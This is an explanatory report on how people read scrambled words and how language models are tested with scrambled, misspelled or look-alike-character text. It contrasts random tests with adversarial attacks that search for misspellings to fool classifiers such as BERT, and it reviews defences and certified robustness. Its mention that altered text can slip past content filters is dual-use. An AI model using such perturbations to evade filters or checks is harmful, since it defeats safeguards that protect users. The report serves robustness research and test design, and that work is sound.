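# Testing language models with text altered the way human readers tolerate

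## How people read scrambled words and what a language model receives

"The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help." Fluent readers of English understand this sentence with little trouble, although four of its twelve words have two letters in the wrong order. Typoglycemia is the popular name for the ability to read words whose inner letters are scrambled but whose first and last letters are in place. Researchers now give the same kind of text to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. In a typical test, researchers scramble the words of a passage by a fixed rule, give the model a task based on the passage, such as answering a question, and compare its answers with those it gives on the original. This scrambling is a perturbation, a controlled change to an input made to see how the output changes.

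A test with altered text can show whether a model still does the task. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also study how it gets from *probelm* to *problem*. They may want to compare both kinds of result with human reading, but the popular account of how people read scrambled words is largely wrong.

### The email and the thesis behind it

Most people know the effect from a text that spread by email in September 2003 and still circulates on social media, as University of Colorado Boulder's *Sramcbled wrods* (2026) notes. The text credits "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with discovering that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last letters are in place. It claims this is because the mind reads the word as a whole and not letter by letter.

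*The 'Cambridge email'*, a web page by reading researchers at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, gives the fullest account of where the scrambled-word email came from. The researchers knew of no Cambridge University study behind it and traced the idea to a doctoral thesis from Nottingham, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976). Rawlinson ran some 36 experiments, counting variants, on adults and children. In some he randomised the middle letters of every word in a passage, and in others he replaced them with x's. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position. One of his aims was to examine the theory, current at the time, that people recognise words by their shape, yet the email presents something close to that theory as the finding.

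The thesis stayed unpublished. In a letter to New Scientist, Rawlinson (1999) recalled that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a page. The rule in his letter kept the first two and last two letters of each word in place, whereas the email keeps only the first and last. Early Swedish and Danish versions of the email still kept two at each end, which led the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit to suspect that the rule changed late in the email's circulation. A six-letter word has two movable letters under Rawlinson's rule and four under the email's, so the number of possible orders rises from 2 to 24.

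Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, showed that text can follow the email's rule and still be hard to read. He applied the rule to news stories of the day, and one became "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient), which most people will have to puzzle over. The email is unusually easy text. In the sentence that promises a total mess, 8 of the 15 words are intact, and these are mostly the short grammatical words that hold a sentence together. Most of the changes to the other words swap neighbouring letters (*porbelm*, where *pborlem* would be harder), and the changed words more or less keep their sound and never turn into other words. The reader can also guess much of what is coming. The claim that only the first and last letters need to be in place is wrong, since readers can tell *salt* from *slat*.

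Finnish correspondents told Davis that their scrambled versions were very hard to read, and one correspondent called the Hebrew version unreadable. These are anecdotes, but Hebrew may plausibly be harder because its script normally leaves out the vowels, so a word has fewer extra letters to help readers identify it.

### What scrambling costs a reader

The email is partly right. People often fail to notice when the middle letters of a word are scrambled, and they cope with this better than with scrambled ends. How much better has to be measured, because how easy a text feels can be a poor guide to how fast someone reads it.

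Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, had thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and for how long. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped adjacent letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words. The swap fell inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

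| Place of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

Readers of altered text made more and longer fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot. (The author manuscript gives the loss of speed for inner letters as 12%, but the two speeds give 11%, the figure the Cambridge researchers also quote.) The students still answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half of them reported a few words they had not understood.

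As Rayner and colleagues point out, these figures almost certainly understate how much scrambling hinders readers, because most of the words in each sentence were intact. The swaps were also mild. Shuffling all the inner letters of a long word makes a harder test than anything in the table, and we can't estimate from these figures how much it would hinder human readers. A swap in a compound word is harder to read when it crosses the join between the two parts, so *susnhine*, where it crosses the join between *sun* and *shine*, is harder than *sunhsine*.

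Replacing letters disrupts reading far more than moving them. In a 1975 experiment by Rayner and a colleague, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones (*pncblem*), tripled when the replacements looked different (*prkylem*), and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced those at the beginning (*fyoblem*). The difference between moving and replacing letters would be small if readers relied on context alone, so they must be using the letters, even when they are out of place.

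### Swapped letters against replaced letters

Psychologists use this contrast in experiments. In the transposed-letter effect, people process a string with two letters swapped, such as *jugde* for *judge*, as more like the original word than they do a string with those letters replaced.

Researchers usually test how people read scrambled words with masked priming. A computer flashes a string of letters, called the prime, too briefly for the participant to be aware of it. A target then appears, and the participant presses a button to say whether it is a real word. The participant responds sooner if the prime has already activated the right word in memory. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, Manuel Perea and Stephen Lupker used this method to show that people respond faster to USHER after *uhser* than after *ushre*. A swap in the middle therefore leaves the prime closer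 to the word than a swap at the end.

That effect could come from shared letters alone, without readers activating the word *usher*. So Perea and Lupker also tried targets related to the base word only by meaning. They showed 120 Canadian students a target such as COURT after a 40-millisecond prime, which was *judge*, *jugde* or *judpe*. *Judge* and *court* share only the letter *u*, so any gain must come from the meaning of *judge*. Compared with unrelated primes of the same type, intact words like *judge* sped up responses by 14.5 milliseconds and versions with two letters swapped by 11. Versions with a replaced letter sped them up by 3 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Swapping the last two letters instead (*judeg*) also eliminated the gain.

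These effects are tiny and visible only as averages over many trials, and the direct statistical test of whether the three types of prime differed fell just short of the usual threshold. But a further experiment found the same pattern, which did not fit the leading models of reading at the time. Those models tied each letter to a numbered slot. *Judpe* matches *judge* in four of the five slots, while *jugde* matches it in only three, so *judpe* should have been the better prime.

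### Word shape or letters

One explanation, given in the email itself, is that readers recognise the word as a whole. More specifically, the theory is that they recognise its outline, the pattern of letters that rise above the line, hang below it or do neither. James Cattell proposed the idea in 1886, and it had respectable evidence behind it. *The Science of Word Recognition* (Larson, 2005), a review for typographers by a Microsoft reading psychologist, describes the findings. People identify a letter better inside a word than inside a jumble. They read lowercase text 5 to 10% faster than capitals, which all have the same height, and AlTeRnAtInG case slows them down. When *test* is misspelled, proofreaders miss *tesf*, which keeps the outline, 13% of the time and *tesc*, which breaks it, 7% of the time.

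These results don't require readers to recognize words by their outlines. An *f* looks more like a *t* than a *c* does, so a proofreader who checks individual letters would make the same mistakes as one who relies on outlines. People have had much less practice reading capitals, which may be why they read them more slowly. Familiar letter combinations may explain why letters are easier to recognize inside words.

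Experiments comparing the two have found that readers rely more on a word's letters than on its outline. In a 1975 study that Larson describes, Keith Rayner put a false string in place of the word *chart* and changed it to *chart* while the reader's eye was jumping towards it. People are effectively blind during such a jump, so they saw the false string only in their peripheral vision. When the string was *chart* from the start, they spent 210 milliseconds on the word. They took 240 with *chovt*, which has the same outline and some of the same letters, 280 with *chyft*, which has some of the letters but the wrong outline, and 300 with *ebovf*, which has the right outline but none of the letters. The outline did seem to help when some of the letters were also right. But readers were as fast with CHART, whose outline is very different, as they were when nothing changed, so they had picked up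 the identity of the letters regardless of their shape.

Denis Pelli and colleagues used very faint print to test whether people recognise words as wholes. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains that how well people read faint words depended entirely on how well they identified each letter separately. If people recognised words as wholes, a long word should be easier to make out than a single letter, because it contains more information.

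Scrambled text counts against the outline theory, because moving letters usually changes a word's outline. *Judge* has a tall letter in third place and one that hangs below the line in fourth. *Judpe* keeps that pattern and *jugde* reverses it, yet swapped strings like *jugde* were the ones that worked as primes. Perea and Lupker did not choose their words to test outlines, so this example is weak evidence, but it agrees with the rest.

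Larson concludes in his review, which Language Hat's blog post *Word Recognition* quotes at length, that word shape is "no longer a viable model of word recognition". A decade later, Larson and Carter's *Sitka* (2015), a chapter on designing a typeface, still cited the review for the view that people recognise individual letters first and build the word from them. Papers on language models sometimes misreport this research. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Meta's Llama models handle scrambled words, cites Larson for the claim that people recognise words mainly by matching whole shapes, which is the view he wrote to refute. It also cites Rayner's 2006 paper for the claim that recognition stays stable as long as the first and last letters are in place, though that paper's main point is that scrambling always makes reading harder. The study's contrast between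 models and people depends on these citations, but its measurements of the models do not.

### Letters in uncertain positions

Most researchers now accept some version of parallel letter recognition, in which the reader identifies the letters of a word at the same time and the letters together activate words in memory. *The Role of Orthography and Visual Form on Word Recognition* (Kelly, 2016) describes broad agreement that a reader has to register both which letters a word has and where they are, but several competing accounts of how readers register letter position.

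Open-bigram models describe a word by its ordered pairs of letters, including pairs with other letters in between, rather than by letters in slots. *Judge* has ten pairs: *ju, jd, jg, je, ud, ug, ue, dg, de* and *ge*. *Jugde* has nine of these, lacking only *dg*, and *judpe* has six. In the simplest version, every pair counts equally, so *jugde* is the closer match, as in the experiments. *Salt* and *slat* share five of their six pairs, which makes them easy to confuse but still distinct.

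Overlap models still assign letters to slots, but treat their positions as imprecise. A *g* in fourth place is strong evidence for a *g* in fourth place and weaker evidence for one in third or fifth. When two neighbouring letters swap places, each provides slightly weaker evidence for the original word, whereas a replaced letter provides none. This also explains why words are harder to read when letters move a long way. A related model by Dennis Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita treats reading as a decision based on noisy evidence. A reader who is fairly sure of the letters R, E, A and D, but less sure of their order, doesn't need to wait for more information, because *raed* is not a word. Norris and other staff at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit report that this model reads the email correctly.

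Models of human word recognition are still incomplete. Swapping two consonants (*caniso* for *casino*) makes a better prime than swapping two vowels (*cisano*), but most of the models treat consonants and vowels alike. *Masked Form Priming as a Function of Letter Position* tested current models using primes that differed from the target in their first, middle or final letters. Primes with different final letters worked best, which none of the models had predicted, and the first and last letters showed no special weight. So the most familiar part of the folklore, that the outer letters are especially important, holds for ordinary reading speed but not for every measure of word recognition.

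### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary, which its developers compile by finding the strings that occur most often in a large body of text. Common words have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits anything else into shorter pieces that have entries, down to single characters if necessary. Each entry has a number, and the model receives these numbers instead of letters.

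Wei and colleagues restricted their experiments to words that the Llama tokenizer keeps whole. *Relationship* is one of them, so it reaches the model as a single token. They scrambled it to *relatinioshp*, which rearranges five of its ten inner letters. A string like that is far too rare to earn an entry, and the tokenizer has to make it up from fragments. The cut might fall like this, though the exact pieces differ from one tokenizer to another:

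- *relationship*: one token, `relationship`
- *relatinioshp*: four tokens, `relat` + `ini` + `osh` + `p` (an illustrative cut)

To a person, these are two strings of the same twelve letters, with the first six and the last one in the same places. The model receives one number in the first case and four different numbers in the second. The number for *relationship* is an arbitrary label that contains no information about spelling. Any ability the model has to work with a token's spelling comes from training. A tokenizer will also usually give CHART and *chart* different numbers, though Rayner's readers treated them as the same.

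The model first converts each token number into a representation, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that it looks up in a table learned in training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs one round of computation that adjusts every token's list, so a token has a new representation after each layer. The token *bank* starts with the same list in every sentence, but in later layers its list in a sentence about rivers differs from its list in a sentence about loans.

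Attention heads bring in information from the surrounding tokens by copying it from some token positions to others. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it and takes most from those with the highest weights. A layer has many heads, and they can specialise. One might draw mainly on the previous token and another on an earlier mention of the same word. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's representation into a probability for every token that might come next.

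The model therefore has to combine a scrambled word's fragments somewhere in its layers. In models like Llama, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the example split above, the final `p` is the first position that can combine information from all four fragments. For this reason, Wei and colleagues compare the representation of a scrambled word's last fragment with that of the intact word at each layer.

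Only a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and can read the words in a photograph or screenshot, receives the shapes of letters. It receives an image as pixels, so the outline of each word and the shape of each letter are available to it, as they are to a person.

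## How these tests differ from adversarial attacks

A researcher testing a model on misspelled words can generate the misspellings by a rule fixed in advance, such as shuffling each word's inner letters at random. An adversarial attack instead searches, within set limits, for a change that makes a particular model fail. For the word *problem*, it might try *porblem*, *prbolem* and *probelm* on the model and keep the one that makes it fail. The two procedures can produce identical texts, and papers often call both attacks. But an accuracy of 60% under a fixed rule means that the model handled 60% of the altered texts correctly, while under an adversarial attack it means that for 60% of the texts the search found no change that made the model fail.

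### Average case and worst case

Take a model *f* and an item that consists of a text *x* and its correct answer *y*. An attacker also needs a permitted set *B(x)*, which contains every altered version of *x* that the attacker may use, and a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the permitted text with the highest loss:

`x* = the x′ in B(x) that maximizes loss(f(x′), y)`

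The matching score is worst-case accuracy, which Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, call robust accuracy. Write `correct(x′)` for 1 if the model answers *y* when given *x′*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

`worst case = average over items of [minimum of correct(x′) over all x′ in B(x)]`

A single wrong answer anywhere in *B(x)* loses the whole item.

A reading-based test uses a rule *Q* that produces altered text at random at a chosen severity *s*, for instance by scrambling a given share of each word's inner letters. The rule takes no account of *f*. The score at each severity is:

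`average case at s = average over items of [average of correct(x′) over x′ drawn from Q(x, s)]`

If the rule draws only from *B(x)*, the worst case can't be higher than the average, because a minimum is never higher than a mean. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) drew the same contrast for images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They tested classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, at five severities each, and complained that researchers had come to use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

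Some papers instead measure stability, which is how little the output changes, whether or not it is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is therefore perfectly stable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines stability separately from worst-case robustness.

How an attacker searches for damaging changes depends on her access to the model. If she can see its internals, she can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses this calculation to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens predicted to increase the loss most, then runs the model on them to find the most damaging one. For each chosen replacement, it also tests a random token in the same position, to measure how much of the damage comes from the choice of token rather than from any change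 at all.

An attacker can also target the words that matter most. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, sampled typos for the important words in a question and kept the edit most likely to succeed. On a set of school maths problems, one edit lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%.

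### Why a score of 90% can hide an easy target

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the random scrambles of every item, so it scores 90% on the reading-based test. If an attacker has 20 independent tries at each item, the model gets all of them right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Its score under attack is therefore about 12%, because the attacker finds a failure on the other 88% of items. With 50 tries, the attacker finds a failure on 99.5% of items.

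The tries won't really be independent, because failures cluster. Some questions are so easy that no scramble hurts, and others the model would get wrong in almost any form. Here are three ways to arrive at the same average:

| Where the failures fall | Average accuracy | Items broken in 20 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every item fails on 10% of its scrambles | 90% | 88% |
| Half the items fail on 20% of their scrambles, half never fail | 90% | 49% |
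| One item in ten always fails, the rest never do | 90% | 10% |

For an attacker who draws scrambles at random, the figure lies between 10% and 88%. The first try alone breaks 10% of items, and clustering of failures on the same items can only lower the figure from 88%. The average isn't enough to tell where in this range a model falls, so the tester has to run several scrambles of each item and report how the failures are spread across items.

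Real attackers may do better than 88%, though, because they don't draw at random. They avoid repeats, and they can build on whichever change lowered the model's confidence most. But they need enough versions to choose from. *Form* can be rearranged in only one way if its outer letters stay in place, while a sentence of ten five-letter words, each with three different inner letters, has about 60 million versions. In work on images, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, a 2019 paper, cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

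### Limits on the change

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the text, since an attacker who could rewrite the question freely would always succeed. A common limit is on edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Attacks that replace whole words usually have to keep the meaning similar instead, for example by using only synonyms.

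These limits are easy to compute, but they only indirectly measure whether a person would still read the text the same way. In the masked priming example, *judpe* has an edit distance of one from *judge* and *jugde* has a distance of two, yet people process *jugde* as closer to *judge*. (Some versions count a swap as one edit, which makes it a tie.) In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) found that many attacks rely on intuition, such as the assumption that changing one or two letters does no harm. In their own work on look-alike characters, a simple statistical model predicted legibility from the number of letters changed and the distance of the replacements from the originals. Its predictions agreed with the researchers' judgements only 56.7% of the time.

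A reading-based test should use measured readability as its limit, which means giving the altered text to people and recording what they can recover. Whether people can read a text and whether a model can are separate questions, so there are four possible results:

| | The model copes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | *probelm*: two inner letters swapped | *Ĉôffêê*: accents added to most letters |
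| **People can't, or struggle** | *lbmeorp*: every letter of *problem* shuffled | *tnelis* alone: *listen* or *silent*? |

Results depend on the model. A 2019 classifier with a spelling defence lost no accuracy on swaps like *probelm*, while taggers from the same year did badly on accented text that people read easily. For fully shuffled words, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports earlier work in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, coped with heavily disrupted letter order. No one can identify *tnelis* without context, because its letters fit *listen* and *silent* equally well.

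Attackers look for text that people can read but the model misreads. If their limit on changes allows unreadable text, some of their successes will be texts like *tnelis*, which could be *listen* or *silent*, so the model isn't at fault for failing. Text that only the model can read is useless to attackers, and testers find it only by continuing to increase the severity after people can no longer read the text. Content filters may also miss altered messages that people still understand.

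### Chosen misspellings and a defence

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, ran a true attack on models that label one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, with limits borrowed from the scrambled-word story. The attacker could swap two neighbouring inner letters, drop or add an inner letter, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not change first or last letters, short words or common grammatical words.

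For single edits, they tried every permitted change until the model's answer flipped. Their strongest classifier used BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Without help it did worse than a coin toss after one well-chosen edit:

| Attacker's allowance per review | BERT alone | BERT with word recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| One swap | 64.1% | 88.3% |
| One dropped letter | 59.2% | 81.1% |
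| One keyboard slip | 54.3% | 78.8% |
| One added letter | 46.2% | 78.0% |
| Any one of these | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| Any two of these | 24.6% | 68.0% |

People recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews that had fooled the model, and in 49 of 50 unaltered ones. This comparison checks whether the meaning survived, but it doesn't measure how much the misspellings slow a reader down.

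The defence, in the right-hand column, is a separate word recogniser that corrects the review before BERT receives it. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so *beautiful* and *beuatiful* are the same input and swaps have no effect. It also uses the surrounding words and is trained to restore misspelled text. When it doesn't recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as *a*. The table shows the version with the neutral word.

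When Pruthi and colleagues misspelled words at random, the recogniser with the neutral word got 10.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the one with the larger backup. Yet under the single-edit attack, BERT scored 75% with the neutral-word recogniser and 73% with the other. The gap is small, but the less accurate recogniser also led to higher scores for the other types of classifier they tested.

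A defence that is better on average can be worse against an attacker. The proposed explanation is sensitivity, which is roughly the share of an attacker's possible misspellings that reach the classifier as different inputs. An attacker who can produce fewer different inputs has fewer chances to find one that works. For models like BERT, sensitivity was 14.7% with the larger backup and 11.3% with the neutral word.

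### Look-alike letters at random

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) also call their method an attack, but it better fits the definition of a reading-based test. Their program, VIPER, replaces each letter of a text with probability *p*, choosing at random from up to 20 characters that resemble it, without querying the model. They divide the model's average score at each value of *p* by its score on clean text, a ratio this report calls retention.

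Six people tried to recover the original sentences. Even with *p* at 0.8, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average, and they found sentences with added accents hardly more difficult than clean ones. Programs did much worse on altered text. With 40% of characters replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored less than 60% of what they had scored on clean text. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its score at a *p* of only 0.1. The programs did about equally badly on accents and on the more varied look-alikes, although people found the accents much easier.

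VIPER still partly resembles an attack. Eger and colleagues chose look-alike characters because they expected them to cause errors, since the models of the time treated *e* and *ê* as unrelated symbols. They wanted text that people can read but that makes language software "fail blatantly". The rule therefore targets a known weakness of models in general, though it doesn't search for the failures of any one model. At a *p* of 0.5, training on altered text recovered about 12 percentage points in word labelling, and training on it while also giving the models information about what letters look like recovered about 20.

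The name of a test is a poor guide to its type. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a later benchmark, lists inner-letter shuffling and full shuffling among its "attacks", but applies them with a set probability. *BERT-Defense* (2021) describes the benchmark as "cognitively inspired" and supposed to fool machines but not humans, though this description doesn't fit full shuffling well, since it moves every letter. Gan and colleagues' typos fall between the two types. They found the typos by attacking open models, then gave the same questions to larger closed models, which also lost accuracy. The texts were fixed before the closed models were tested, but they were far from a random sample of typos.

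### Typing errors

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, which imitates the typing errors people make in 12 languages. It doesn't simulate an attacker or model how people read. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. It makes more errors in longer words and leaves numbers unchanged.

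MulTypo leaves the first letter of a word unchanged, as the rule in the scrambled-word email does, but it does so because typists rarely get that letter wrong. The last letter is the most likely to change, and swaps at the end of a word slow reading more than swaps inside it. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the typos looked natural, and MulTypo did better than a cruder generator in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic. Natural-looking typos can still be hard to read, so these ratings can't serve as a human baseline, which is the measured accuracy of people on the same items.

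The tests covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with typos equal to 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. Accuracy fell as typos increased, but by very different amounts. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models were almost unaffected when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. On school maths, they fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the 70% rate.

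Larger models usually lost less of their score. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% and the largest 3.7%, though the largest and smallest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but didn't make models more resistant to typos. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more resistant either. Across eight languages at the 10% rate, scores in the Gemma and OLMo families fell least in English and most in Russian. In the Qwen family, scores fell less in four other languages than in English, and most in Bengali.

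Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model maths problems with three kinds of typo, all at the 70% rate. It scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history and 12% with the cruder generator's errors. Some of the gap may come from MulTypo's protection of numbers, if the other methods lacked it, and from some changes of meaning in the Wikipedia set. Even so, the typo rate alone evidently doesn't determine how difficult a text is, so an average score applies only to the method used to produce the typos.

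### What a score can guarantee

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, because it produces a specific text that the model gets wrong. A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. As Jones and colleagues point out, accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. They tested a BERT system protected by Pruthi's typo corrector, using a simple attack that could put a typo in every word, and accuracy fell to 35.3% on average over six tasks. Their attack could make many more edits than the one in Pruthi's experiment, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the drop shows that the earlier figures were far from a general guarantee.

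A lower limit requires a mathematical argument that covers every permitted change. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtained one for a classifier of news stories. They could guarantee correct answers on 38.8% of stories against any single edit and on 13.93% against any two. The true worst case may be better, since a story without a guarantee isn't necessarily one the model gets wrong. Putting the two limits together:

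`certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack`

Jones and colleagues found a way to compute the middle term exactly. Their system converts words and their typos into a small set of shared codes before the classifier receives them, which leaves few enough distinct inputs for a computer to check them all. The system averaged 71.3% over the six tasks. However, some different words end up with the same code, so the classifier can't tell them apart. All these guarantees apply only to the permitted set of changes, so one that covers two edits in a story doesn't extend to a story with every word scrambled.

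An average score estimates how accurate a model is on randomly altered text. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen items right, with one scramble each, its true average under that rule is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives formal guarantees for random changes that preserve meaning. But averages are weak evidence about attacks. Even a model with no failures in 1,000 draws could have a failure rate of 0.3%. If that rate held for every item, an attacker with 1,000 random tries at each would cause failures on 95% of them.

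Each text's severity label must also be accurate. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) requests altered maths problems at one of five severity levels, then measures how much each text changed and labels it with the level it reached. Without a check like this, a model may seem to cope with severe noise when the noise was mild.

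Texts altered by a fixed rule don't depend on the model, so a researcher can compare several models and people on the same texts. An adversarial attack produces different texts for each model, so people who read the ones that fooled BERT are taking a test built around BERT's mistakes.

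## Making the test text and checking that people can read it

Comparing models and people on altered text requires a rule that is precise enough for someone else to produce the same text again. "Scramble the inner letters" isn't. It leaves open which words to change, how many letters to move in each, what to do with numbers, and what to do when a random shuffle happens to return the original word. A researcher can settle these questions with five choices, in this order:

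1. The reading effect, which determines the conditions the test needs. For the transposed-letter effect, she needs *jugde* and a string that replaces the same two letters, such as *jupte*. (*Judpe* replaces only one.)
2. The eligible words, for example every word of five or more letters that isn't a name.
3. The letters to move in each word.
4. The severity, meaning both the share of words to change and how much to change each one.
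5. The random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The same program with the same seed always produces the same scramble.

She then generates the text, saves it, and gives that copy to every model and every human participant. If she wants several scrambles of each item, she repeats this with a different seed for each scramble.

### Ways to move the letters

Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Scramble*, altered text in more than 20 ways and tested eight language models on it. Five of their operations, applied here to *relationship*, rearrange letters as follows:

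| Operation | What it does | Example | Letters out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-letter | Shuffles everything between the first and last letters | *rtnieahilosp* | 10 |
| Whole-word | Shuffles every letter | *hoprialtnesi* | 12 |
| Beginning | Swaps the first two letters | *erlationship* | 2 |
| End | Swaps the last two letters | *relationshpi* | 2 |
| Reversed | Writes the word backwards | *pihsnoitaler* | 12 |

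Only inner-letter scrambling follows the rule in the scrambled-word email. Reversal looks about as destructive as a whole-word shuffle, but it loses no information. Anyone who knows that *netsil* is reversed can recover *listen*, whereas the shuffled *tnelis* could be *listen* or *silent*. A model's score on reversed text therefore depends partly on whether it detects the reversal.

Yu and colleagues also inserted and deleted letters, and reordered whole words and sentences. Those changes may be worth testing, but doing well on reordered sentences doesn't show that a model can handle reordered letters.

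### The scramble ratio

The scramble ratio is the share of a word's movable letters that a test scrambles:

`scramble ratio = letters scrambled ÷ letters that the rule allows to move`

Wei and colleagues keep the first and last letters in place, so *relationship* has ten movable letters. Their program takes an unbroken run of these letters, shuffles it and puts it back. At a ratio of 0.5 the run is five letters long:

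- original: `relati` + `onshi` + `p`
- scrambled: `relati` + `niosh` + `p`

Scrambling 5 of the 10 movable letters in *relationship* gives *relatinioshp*. The test used scrambling ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A quarter of 10 letters is 2.5, so anyone repeating the test needs a rule for rounding.

The ratio counts every letter shuffled, including any that end up where they started. Shuffling *onshi* into *noshi* turns *relationship* into *relatinoship*, which counts as 0.5 even though only two letters are out of place. On average, a random shuffle of different letters leaves one of them in place. Yu and colleagues illustrate scrambling six inner letters of *Typoglycemia* with *Tygoplymecia*, in which only four are out of place.

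People also find words harder to read when letters move a long way. In *relatinioshp*, five letters move a total of 8 places. In *relatishionp*, the same five letters move a total of 12 places, but the ratio is 0.5 for both. A researcher who reports the ratio should also report how many letters ended up out of place and how far they moved on average.

In some of their tests, Yu and colleagues set severity by the number of inner letters to alter, from one to four, instead of by the share. Two letters are two thirds of the inner letters in *judge* but a fifth of those in *relationship*, so altering a fixed number distorts short words much more.

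Wei and colleagues used only words that had at least ten letters and were single tokens when intact, and they required every scramble to differ from the original. Of the 20,000 samples they drew from a reading-comprehension dataset, 7,556 qualified. This selection allows a clean comparison between one token and several fragments, but the results apply to long, common words and may not carry over to ordinary prose.

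### Choices that distort the results

Yu and colleagues print a maths problem that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved correctly with the inner letters of its words shuffled. Only 28 of the problem's 70 words (40%), not counting numerals, are scrambled, fewer than its opening suggests: "Jluie wtnas to gvie her firoatve cusoin a $2345 mtinauon bkie". Another 29 words have three letters or fewer, so the shuffle can't change them. The remaining 13 could have changed but came out intact. Eleven of those have four letters, and randomly shuffling two different inner letters restores the original order half the time. The sentence about how much Julie has saved contains no scrambled words.

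Shuffling each word again until it differs from the original would solve part of this problem, but it can't change words like *been* or *good*, whose two inner letters are the same. The researcher should report the share of words that actually changed, because this share can differ widely between two passages scrambled by the same rule if one has more short words.

Numbers in maths problems should be left unaltered. Changing $2345 to $2435 changes the correct answer, so a model that read the altered problem accurately would be marked wrong. Yu and colleagues' example leaves the digits alone, but numbers written as words are easier to overlook. Rearranging the inner letters of *three* can produce *there*, which removes the quantity from the problem.

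Scrambling names can also cause trouble. Julie appears once as *Jluie* and twice as *Jilue*. She is the only named person in her problem, but in a story with several characters a model might reasonably treat these as two people. A scrambled name can also become another word, as when *Brian* becomes *Brain*. It is simplest to leave names intact. If the test needs scrambled names, each should be scrambled the same way throughout.

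Another choice is whether to scramble the instructions. Yu and colleagues give two conflicting formulas, one that scrambles the question before inserting it into the prompt and one that scrambles the whole prompt. Their printed example matches the first, with the instructions left clean. Someone who rebuilt the test from the second would also scramble the directions for formatting the answer, so a model could solve the problem but be marked wrong for its format.

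Scrambling the options in a multiple-choice question can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Suppose the correct option is *theatre* and the test displays it as *tehtare*. A model that answers "theatre" has read the option correctly, but a program that looks for an exact match with the displayed text will mark it wrong. Scrambling only the question avoids this. If the researcher wants to test scrambled options too, she can label them with letters and ask for the letter.

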